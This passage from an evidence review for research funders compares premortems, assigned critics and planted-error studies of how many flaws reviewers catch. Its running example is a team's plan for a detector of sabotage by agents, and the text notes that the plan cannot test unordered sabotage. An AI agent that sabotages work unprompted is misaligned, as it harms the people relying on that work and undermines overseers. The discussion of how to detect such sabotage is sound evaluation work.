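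*The premortem* reports that premortems lowered confidence more than any other method, and about twice as much as either kind of list. Both lists also lowered confidence more than the control did. The researchers credited the premortem's effect partly to treating the failure as certain and partly to focusing on reasons for it. When participants went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This may only be because it had fallen the most in that group, but a team could also lose confidence, fix a few minor problems and end up reassured about a plan that still has a fatal flaw.

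Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Everyone in the flu experiment saw the same plan, so the results cannot show whether a premortem lowers confidence more for a bad plan than for a good one. If it lowers confidence by 20 points for both, a funder that requires authors to be at least 60% confident in their plan would reject more flawed plans after premortems, but also more sound ones.

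*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, repeated the comparison with a simpler plan. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. The premortem group imagined that this plan had failed completely, a second group imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = .024). The reported effect is large (d = 0.81), but with about 18 students in each group the estimate is very imprecise.

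The plan's obvious flaw is that the email looks like a phishing attempt, so careful students would delete it. A student who noticed this could have given the same confidence rating as one who attributed the plan's failure to the weather. The poster leaves evaluating the quality of students' reasons and solutions to future studies.

In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and her colleagues compared people doing a premortem alone with people doing one in a group. They found no significant difference in confidence or in how well people thought they understood the plan. The researchers took this as a sign that working in a group did no harm, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

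Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, failed to replicate two related effects reported by Sanna and Schwarz in 2004. Sanna and Schwarz had reported that students became less overconfident before an exam if they listed reasons why they might do poorly. The exercise also seemed to eliminate the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. Listing reasons for a possible failure differs from a premortem, in which someone declares that the failure has happened, but the two are similar enough that the failed replication is a reason for caution about small experiments in this area.

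Another related technique has done better. In four experiments, *Backward planning* found that people who planned a task from finish to start predicted longer completion times than people who planned forwards. In the fourth experiment, their predictions were also less biased. This result is more useful than a drop in confidence, because the lower expectations were closer to the truth.

### Better reasons

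Two experiments, both with professionals, tested whether premortems produce better reasons as well as more of them. *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation of material frauds* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) studied auditors thinking up ways fraud might have occurred. According to Dickinson, the participants were 111 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms, and those who used a premortem identified more and better risks than those who brainstormed. The premortem apparently helped even auditors, whose job already includes suspecting other people's figures.

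Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring a hit rate. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

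The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. They called these "black swans", meaning risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both. The panel also checked which teams had named the black swans.

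The premortem teams found more high-quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan and were better at naming the black swans. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), Gallop's thesis on the comparison, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, but not in all of them. Still, this is good evidence, because the panel judged the answers partly against what had gone wrong.

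The study has some weaknesses. Each team produced one set of risks, so the effective sample is about 20 teams, or ten for each method. The scoring also favoured surprising risks. The four-month wait in the detector plan is highly plausible but dull, and might not have scored above 70 for creativity even though such a delay can make a project fail.

It is also unclear which part of the premortem produced the advantage. In Klein's version people write alone before they talk, whereas brainstorming usually starts with talking. Keysor and her colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which groups brainstorming together came up with fewer unique ideas than people working alone. If the torpedo teams followed Klein's procedure, some of their advantage may have come from writing alone first. A fairer comparison would be an exercise in which everyone writes down what might go wrong without first being told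 that the project has failed.

### Blaming outside causes

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) is by far the largest test of premortems, and its results are the least favorable to them. It reports three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people recruited online. In the first two studies, 937 people predicted results in the NBA basketball playoffs and 708 made predictions for fantasy football. In the third, 615 people set a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people predicted how many of 20 anagrams they would solve. Everyone except the health group could earn money from a good result.

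After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. People doing a premortem imagined that they had done badly. Others did a "preparade", in which they imagined doing well, or a "preflection", in which the instructions suggested neither success nor failure. A control group skipped the exercise. Each study compared three of these four conditions. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

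The premortem lowered confidence, as in the earlier experiments, and the difference was clearest between people who imagined failure and people who imagined success. Those who imagined failure also blamed more factors outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer that involved their own skill or effort. They did no more to improve their results than anyone else.

The last finding matters most for research plans, because a team that becomes less confident but changes nothing has gained little from the premortem. The earlier experiments measured only confidence, so they could not have revealed this problem.

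Luck decides many basketball games, so blaming it is reasonable. But luck should play a similar part in success and failure, so this defense of premortems does not explain why people found more causes within their own control when they imagined success.

A more serious objection is that these people worked alone on personal predictions. In Klein's procedure, colleagues hear one another's reasons, and a manager is responsible for improving the plan afterwards. One person may blame the weather, but a colleague may well name the mistake that person made. Teamwork might therefore correct the bias, or it might make it worse, since blaming an outsider is the most polite thing to do in a meeting. A study by Luth and colleagues gives some reason to hope that teamwork helps. It followed 187 undergraduates across six classes and found, in Dickinson's summary, that teams using premortems took early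 action to improve their results.

Klein's examples partly fit the pattern of outside blame, since both executives in the environmental project session blamed someone outside the team. The detector team could easily do the same, because the fatal flaw in its plan is one of its own decisions, the kind of cause that people in Gandhi's studies tended to overlook.

Some guides already try to deal with this. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells teams to discard any scenario they cannot control. That removes the excuses without replacing them, so a leader might also ask each person for at least one reason for failure that starts with a choice the team has already made. Gandhi and her colleagues did not test such an instruction. In a CV from late 2023, Gandhi gave the work a new title, *Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, and listed a final field experiment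 as in progress. A field experiment could show whether people also fail to act when the project is their own.

### Flaws found and fixed

*Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which people carried out the plans they had reviewed. Working in small teams, 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech completed six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer overall.

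This result is encouraging, because errors on a course are real failures, and comparing each team with itself controls for differences in ability between teams. But the cadets knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. The challenges also gave quick feedback, whereas a team on an eighteen-month research project may not learn that its plan was flawed until most of the money has been spent.

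*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes premortems on a real research project. The team was designing a tablet that libraries would lend to people with little experience of computers, so that they could get help from a tutor by video. Veinott, who was not on the design team, led six team members through two premortems in a row, the first on the tutoring session and the second on borrowing and returning the tablet. In about an hour and a half, the six listed 30 ways the project could fail and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which no one on the team had considered before.

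Several of the imagined failures were mundane but plausible. A borrower might crush the tablet by dropping it into the returns box. A librarian might make it sound hard to use, or nobody might hear about it. The team also realised that it had worked only with enthusiastic librarians and needed a design that would suit the others too. That is close to a flaw of relevance, because a system that depends on enthusiasts may be useless in an ordinary library.

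The session also suggests that naming an outside cause is not an excuse if the team then plans how to respond to it. The team could not prevent a failure of the mobile network or the video service, but it could make the tablet detect the problem and tell the user that it was temporary and not their fault.

Bettin and her colleagues had no comparison group, so an ordinary meeting of the same length might have produced a similar list. They also judged for themselves which solutions were new. They warn that a premortem cannot guarantee a complete list of risks, and that in dangerous fields it should only supplement more thorough methods.

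### What students and invented plans can show

The table lists the controlled experiments that tested premortems directly. "Confidence" means confidence in a plan, except in the work of Gandhi and her colleagues, where people rated their own prospects.

| Experiment | Participants | What they reviewed | Result of the premortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotman and colleagues | 111 auditors | Possible frauds | More reasons and better reasons than brainstorming |
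| Veinott and colleagues | 178 students | A flu plan | Lower confidence than four alternatives |
| Gallop and colleagues | 101 managers and engineers | A torpedo plan from a real case | Better reasons, and more of the risks that the original planners had missed |
| *Premortem light* | 48 cadets | Their own plans for outdoor challenges | Fewer errors in carrying out the plans |
| Second Michigan Tech experiment | 72 people | Their group's engineering plan | No significant difference in the number of reasons |
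| Third Michigan Tech experiment | 82 people | An unfamiliar, complex plan | More reasons than a worst-case exercise |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 students, then 43 | A password email | Lower confidence; no difference between groups and individuals |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 2,345 people online | Their own predictions and goals | Lower confidence, more outside causes, no extra action |

Experiments in which students read an invented plan can test whether a change of wording affects how people think. Students are cheap to recruit, and an experimenter can give them all the same plan and the same amount of time. The drop in confidence has appeared with several kinds of task, so it is probably real, at least in the short term. But some of it may be politeness, because students who have just been asked to imagine a complete failure can guess that the experimenter expects a lower rating.

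The same experiments are a poor test of Klein's main idea, which is that people already know about problems but are afraid to mention them. A student judging a flu plan written by strangers has no boss present and no favourite project to protect. Gallop's participants were professionals, but they worked on a torpedo plan in random teams, so they probably weren't afraid to speak either. Everyone also read the same description of the plan, so nobody had private knowledge, as the engineer who knows about the wait at the security office does. These experiments may therefore underestimate how much a premortem can help in an organisation where people are afraid to speak.

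Experiments that use invented situations can also misestimate the size of an effect. In *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change*, Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues (2025) studied nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They found that people's answers about hypothetical choices were a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect but a rough one to its size. If premortems are similar, a funder can expect them to lower real teams' confidence but should not rely on the figure of 0.81 from the password study.

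Researchers could measure the hit rate directly. They could collect old research plans, some with a fatal flaw that later became obvious and some that succeeded, and remove any clue to the outcome. Teams would review the plans using either a premortem or a written critique of the same length. The researchers would then count how often each method found the flaw and how often teams wrongly condemned a sound plan.

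The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. If each team reviewed one flawed plan, an experimenter would need about 97 teams per method, or almost 1,000 people in teams of five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 60%. An experiment with ten teams per method, like the torpedo experiment, could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30% against 90%. Having each team review several plans would reduce the number of teams needed.

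A funder could gather weaker evidence with almost no extra work by keeping each premortem's list of possible causes of failure and, when a project fails, checking whether the actual cause was on its list. If the cause is usually missing, the premortems are not finding the flaws that matter. If it is usually there, the teams found the flaw and failed to fix it.

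## Experiments on assigned critics

Almost nobody has tested murder boards or red teams in a controlled experiment. American intelligence agencies strongly encourage analysts to question their own conclusions using structured techniques, but RAND, a research institute, found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether these techniques improve the analysis.

Researchers have often tested a simpler arrangement, in which a small group hears from an assigned critic. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969 of the two main versions, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

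### Attacking a plan or proposing another

A devil's advocate only has to attack the plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also works out a full counter-plan, usually from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two plans. The aim is to expose assumptions that the planners have stopped noticing.

A devil's advocate might tell the detector team that its sabotaged records all come from agents that were ordered to sabotage, and leave the team to fix the problem. In dialectical inquiry, the critic would have to propose a rival project, such as a detector trained only on honest jobs that flags anything unusual. To defend its own plan, the team would have to explain why it wants sabotaged records at all, and what kind of sabotage they should resemble. The flaw might well come up then, even if the critic had not spotted it.

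Cosier, a management researcher, suggested that criticism alone could bring the same benefits as a counter-plan. Omitting the counter-plan would save a funder a lot of money, since designing a rival to every proposal might take weeks. But a counter-plan sometimes includes a way to fix the original plan's flaws.

### Better decisions, according to judges

In a typical experiment, groups read about a struggling company and recommend a strategy. Judges then rate the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The comparison groups usually either receive a staff expert's analysis that nobody has criticised (the "expert approach") or talk until they agree (the consensus approach).

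The best-known comparison is a 1986 laboratory study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. Groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

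Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups with either kind of critic made better recommendations than the average of what their members produced alone. The debate therefore seems to make better use of what people already know. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed middle managers through repeated exercises. Both methods worked better with practice, which suggests that one-off experiments may underestimate them.

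Reviews of this research are mostly favourable. Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite as evidence that assigned critics improve group decisions. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, sampled a literature of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. A funder cannot use either review to estimate how often assigned critics catch fatal flaws or wrongly stop sound plans. A judge's rating of a business strategy depends on many things besides whether the group found a fatal flaw, and it would not record that a group had wrongly rejected a sound strategy.

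The evidence is less clear on which method is better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports the opposite result from the 1986 study. Among its 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game, one with students and one with experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry performed better and participants liked it more. Fjermestad finds that devil's advocacy does better in experiments, where most participants are students, while case and field studies with practising managers support dialectical inquiry. The field studies are closer to real planning, but a company that goes to the trouble of building a counter-plan may also be unusually serious about the decision. Given these mixed results, a funder could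 reasonably choose devil's advocacy because it is cheaper.

The comparison with the expert approach is also a weak test, because a group that gets a report plus a critique has more to think about than a group that gets only the report. Some experiments had no live critic. In Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), people received the material in writing or on videotape. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that written criticism helps even individuals working alone, and that in the usual group experiments every member has the same information, so the gains may come from each person thinking harder about it. This is encouraging for a funder that wants to send a team a critical memo, but such experiments cannot show whether appointing a critic gets people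 to reveal what they have been keeping to themselves.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and in 1983 it abolished the traditional role. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. The Church had replaced an official critic with a sincere one, and psychologists disagree about how much that difference matters.

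Supporters of assigned critics argue that the role makes objections safe to raise. A junior engineer who has to criticise the director's plan is doing a job, so nobody can call the criticism disloyal. But Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who has studied dissent in juries and companies, argues that people discount criticism from someone who is playing a part. She also thinks listeners never properly engage with such a critic, because there is no point in trying to change the critic's mind.

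Nemeth describes her two experiments on assigned critics in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used the same words.

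Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere critic had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original view.

Nemeth's experiment is the main evidence that an assigned critic can make people surer that they were right, but it is weaker than it sounds. It compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic, and a devil's advocate could do worse than a sincere critic and still do better than no critic. The experiment also counted thoughts, and a person can list several arguments for a view while becoming less confident in it. The case had no right answer, so the more balanced thinkers may not have reached a better figure.

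In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) found that a devil's advocate did no better when everyone knew that the role matched the person's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Groups with a sincere critic, who again used an identical script, produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Assigning the role therefore removed the advantage of sincere criticism, even when the person was known to believe the argument.

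That result casts doubt on whether a funder can combine the benefits of assigned and genuine dissent by giving the role to a real sceptic. But the participants only read scripted comments and could not interrupt the critic or demand an answer. A devil's advocate who kept winning a live exchange might be harder to dismiss. The study's measure was creativity, which helps in repairing a plan but does not show that anyone found its flaws. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues likewise question whether more creative solutions in this kind of research are necessarily better.

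*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, compares real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate, using 201 employees and managers in three-person discussion groups. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half of the groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at what further information each group sought. Groups tend to pick material that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

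Lower confidence was part of the explanation, presumably because less confident groups are more willing to read bad news. In the premortem experiments by Gandhi and her colleagues, people lost confidence but did nothing more to improve their results, so lower confidence probably helps only when people also have a real disagreement, or at least something specific to look up. The 2002 experiment had about 17 groups in each of its four conditions, so it gives only a rough idea of how much better real disagreement is than a devil's advocate, and it does not show that devil's advocates are useless.

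### Getting people to say what they know

Only one engineer on the detector team knows about the four-month wait for records. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member of a group knows something the others don't, and the group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Groups are bad at this; in the original 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, compared with 18% when it was scattered. When only one person knows a fact, no one else can bring it up if that person forgets it or sees no reason to mention it.

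Because these tasks have a right answer, they come closer to measuring a hit rate than ratings of a business strategy do. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, the group almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when every member was wrong at the start, and they did better still when one member was right. Disagreement made them discuss the candidates more intensively, so more of the scattered facts came out. (Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, but their attempt to create disagreement had worked poorly.)

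A funder choosing outside reviewers can look for people who disagree, but an existing board usually can't, as Greitemeyer and colleagues note. They therefore tested assigned disagreement. In groups of three, each member argued for one of three options, whatever they privately thought, and the roles rotated so that everyone argued for every option. These groups mentioned more information than groups in free discussion, including more facts known to only one member, and their lead in mentioning such facts grew over four rounds. Their decisions, however, did not improve significantly with experience.

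In a later experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon report that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which the researchers warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the right answer is better hidden.

Both results give some support to the claim that an assigned critic helps people to speak, though the participants had less to fear from speaking than an engineer who might embarrass the project leader. According to an article in Fortune (2015), people in experiments are far less likely to share what they know if they think the goal is to get along than if they think the task calls for critical thinking. The leader may therefore be able to make objections safer for everyone just by explaining that the meeting calls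 for critical thinking, without appointing a critic.

Real disagreement and an assigned role might work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that had to decide repeatedly whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Only the groups that had a real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate became less inclined to do so. Perhaps the role kept the argument going after the dissenter would otherwise have given in. This seems to conflict with Nemeth's second experiment, but the only dissenter there was the person playing the role, whereas these groups disagreed before anyone was given the role. The finding is especially relevant to a project's mid-term review, since funders so rarely stop a trial that has missed its targets.

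### From small groups to expert panels

Members of a murder board must look for flaws, but an expert who finds one usually believes it is real. This differs from defending an assigned position, so Nemeth's results probably apply less to murder boards than they first seem to. They apply better to a panelist who has found no flaws but objects because the job requires it. Nemeth is also sceptical of red teams because she thinks they often lack authenticity, but she did not test one.

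A critic's sincerity should also matter less when people can check the objection, as the detector team could by opening a few records. The team can't check that way whether companies will ignore the tool, so it has to decide how seriously to take the critic who raises that objection.

A red team may also have weeks to prepare, whereas the critics in Nemeth's experiments had a few scripted comments. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, for a practice that comes close to real dissent. After the firm has decided to buy a stock, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about it. Nemeth expects the work itself to change how the writer thinks. That is plausible, but her evidence is one firm's practice, with nothing to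 compare it to.

The critics in these experiments could only persuade. A murder board with the power to reject a plan can do so even if the team still believes in it, so it matters much less whether the team discounts the criticism. That matters more when the board only prepares people for a decision made elsewhere, or when the funder wants the team to repair the plan. Researchers who have spent a year on a proposal, and whose salaries depend on it, may also defend it harder than a student defends an opinion formed ten minutes earlier.

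These experiments don't show how seniority affects a review. Fjermestad notes that the laboratory studies leave out leadership, although managers clearly shaped the outcome in field settings. A famous panelist's objection is hard to dismiss as play-acting, but it may also stop a junior colleague from raising a better one.

The most useful lesson for a funder is to include at least one reviewer who already doubts the plan. It could find one by asking possible reviewers for a private verdict before they talk to each other. If nobody doubts the plan, a written counter-case is a reasonable substitute. But a sincere sceptic will also persuade the panel to reject some good plans. In the earlier example with a £5,000 review, suppose that adding a sceptic raised the hit rate from 40% to 50% and the false-stop rate from 10% to 15%. Adding the sceptic would gain the funder only £1,000 per plan if a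 sound project were worth £400,000, and would lose it £55,000 per plan if a sound project were worth £2 million.

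## How many planted errors reviewers find

A funder needs to know its reviewers' real hit rate to use calculations like these, but that is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a plan contains. If a panel finds three flaws in the detector plan, its hit rate is 100% if the plan had three and 30% if it had ten, and the panel can't tell which. Researchers get round this by planting a known number of errors in a document, sending it to reviewers who don't know where the errors are, and counting how many the reviewers report.

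Medical journals have run this test on finished manuscripts, and software engineers have run it on documents written before the work begins, which are closer to research plans.

### Journal reviewers

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors and gave it to peer reviewers, who missed two thirds of the major ones. 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, which is one of the most serious flaws a paper can have.

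Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made any difference to the number of weaknesses found. One group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and they did not do significantly better or worse than the others, so the low score is probably not just a result of people making less effort in an experiment.

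The largest test involved about 600 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent each reviewer up to three papers over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, and contained nine major and five minor planted errors. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), the same team reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

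Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance had affected who got the treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, against fewer than 40% of the rest. Reviewers were most likely to miss errors about the study's context. The result for randomisation is mildly encouraging for the review of plans, since a plan would describe the method of randomisation. But a mistake about context in a research plan could easily be a flaw of relevance, like the detector's false alarms.

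A single reviewer in these studies therefore finds between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. At a hit rate of 30%, the £5,000 review in the earlier example would gain the funder £12,000 per plan instead of £27,000.

### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and her colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of teaching, posted a self-taught course to another, and gave a control group no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the control group found 2.13 of the nine major errors (about 24%), while the trained groups found 2.96 (33%) and 3.14 (35%). On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly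 improve how well people detect errors.

Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of those who took the self-taught course recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. The gap was just as wide on the third paper, after the advantage in finding errors had faded. All three papers deserved rejection, so the stricter verdicts were correct. But with no sound paper for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course taught people to recognise bad papers or only to reject more papers. Verdicts also differed more than error detection in Godlee's study. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found just as many weaknesses but had about half the odds of recommending rejection.

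Most untrained reviewers (76%) reached the right verdict despite missing three quarters of the errors, but this is limited reassurance for a funder because each paper contained nine errors. A reviewer with a 24% chance of noticing each error has about a 91% chance of noticing at least one of the nine, if the chances are independent. The detector plan has one fatal flaw, so the same reviewer would have only a 24% chance of finding a good reason to stop it. This calculation may slightly underestimate reviewers, because some BMJ reviewers probably stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper.

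### A paper full of natural errors

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used real errors instead of planted ones. They chose a published study of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 contradictions. For example, one table listed a change of −29.3 in a measure of oxygen use that had gone from 1546 to 1539, a difference of −7. The study also reported check-ups for patients who had already died.

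The team asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to examine the paper's tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Experience and effort helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task found 11.5%.

The 4.7% figure is probably too pessimistic for a funder to use, because checking arithmetic is tedious and reviewers of plans seldom have to do it. It is more useful to know why the figure was so low. When Cole and his colleagues asked people what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Although they had been told to look for errors, many had compared the two groups of patients or looked for the study's conclusions, as they presumably would with any other paper.

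### Giving each reader a job

A requirements document sets out what a software system has to do. Like a research plan, it describes work not yet done, and a mistake in it gets more expensive to fix as the work goes on. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes three ways of inspecting one. In ad hoc reading, inspectors follow their own interests and experience. In checklist-based reading, they work through a list of common defects. In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as a tester or a customer.

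Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested this last method on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Readers with the tester's viewpoint had to design a test for every requirement, checking whether the document gave enough information to do so and whether another requirement would give a contradictory result. Those with the developer's viewpoint sketched a design, and those with the user's viewpoint drafted a manual. Each reader had to make something from the document, which is hard to do while skimming.

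The documents described a cash machine, a car park control system and two pieces of flight software. Each had 16 to 27 pages and 15 to 29 planted defects. The developers first inspected documents in their usual way, then learned one of the viewpoints and inspected different documents. Basili and his colleagues pooled the developers' individual defect lists to simulate teams of three, with one reader for each viewpoint. These teams found significantly more defects than simulated teams using the usual method. But every developer used the new method second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

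The developers never met as teams, partly because meetings in earlier experiments had hardly increased the number of defects found. Groups had lost more defects in discussion than they had gained by noticing new ones. A murder board could guard against such losses by collecting each panelist's written objections before the session.

Checklists have a weaker record. In a 1995 experiment by Porter, which Basili and his colleagues describe, readers who each looked for one class of defect did about 35% better than readers with a checklist, and were no worse at finding other kinds. The checklist readers did no better than those with no method. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists nine publications whose results favour reading from specific viewpoints or similar methods.

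The results don't all agree, though. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) mentions an experiment on design documents in which checklist readers found 70% of defects and readers assigned viewpoints found 69%, though the checklist readers took longer. In another experiment, readers with three different viewpoints covered about the same share of the defects, and mixing the viewpoints gave no clear advantage over using one. Assigning viewpoints is still reasonable, because it takes little effort and seems to do no harm even if it doesn't help.

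For the detector plan, one reviewer could write instructions for a company's first week with the tool. That reviewer would have to specify who answers the alarms, and would soon have to deal with the 1,000 false ones. A second reviewer could draw up a week-by-week schedule and ask the team who supplies the records and how long that takes. A third could write a claim for the company's future safety report, such as "this tool catches sabotage that nobody ordered", and then look in the plan for a test that would justify it. The plan has no such test, and this reviewer would probably notice. A checklist would expose the same flaw only if its author had thought to ask whether the test cases resemble the cases that matter.

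Reviewers can miss many flaws even with detailed guidance. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), master's and doctoral students inspected the design of a home monitoring system using a catalogue of possible flaws and questions for detecting each one. They missed about half of the flaws in the design.

### What more reviewers add

The earlier calculation for two independent reviewers extends to a panel of any size. If each of n reviewers has a chance h of finding any given error, together they find a share of the errors equal to 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 30%, two reviewers find 51% and five find 83%.

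This is too optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In the last column of the table, reviewers still find 30% of nine errors on average, but each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors, a 30% chance of finding each of three others, and no chance of finding the last three.

| Reviewers | Share found if all nine errors are equally hard | Share found if nobody can see three of the nine |
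|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |

Going from five reviewers to ten adds 14 percentage points in the first case and about 5 in the second. The second panel never gets past 67%, however many people the funder hires, so the extra money would be better spent on someone with a different background.

The stem-cell paper suggests that real errors vary widely in how hard they are to spot. If all its discrepancies had been equally hard to see, the chance of all 260 readers missing a particular one would have been about four in a million. Yet none of them noticed that the paper implied a patient had a severity score below zero, which is impossible, while 18% found the easiest discrepancy.

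Comparing lists of flaws that people made separately gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Engineers often have a team go through a process step by step and write down how each step could fail. Suppose two teams do this for the same research plan without talking to each other. The first lists ten real flaws and the second lists eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests it found about 40% of all the flaws. If so, the plan has about 20 flaws. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain.

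The estimate assumes that the teams miss flaws independently. If they share blind spots, it is too low, because a flaw that neither team can see appears on neither list. Two lists that barely overlap are therefore a clear warning that many flaws remain, but two lists that match could mean either that the teams found everything or that they think alike. Cole and his colleagues missed some discrepancies themselves. They knew of 37 after a long analysis of the stem-cell paper, and their readers, most of whom found nothing, spotted two more.

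### From planted errors to real plans

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, because an inserted mistake often clashes with the rest of the document. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested AI models as judges of research proposals. One model approved 77% of a set of good proposals, but only 1% after the researchers planted severe flaws in them. Models were still too lenient towards proposals with subtler, natural flaws.

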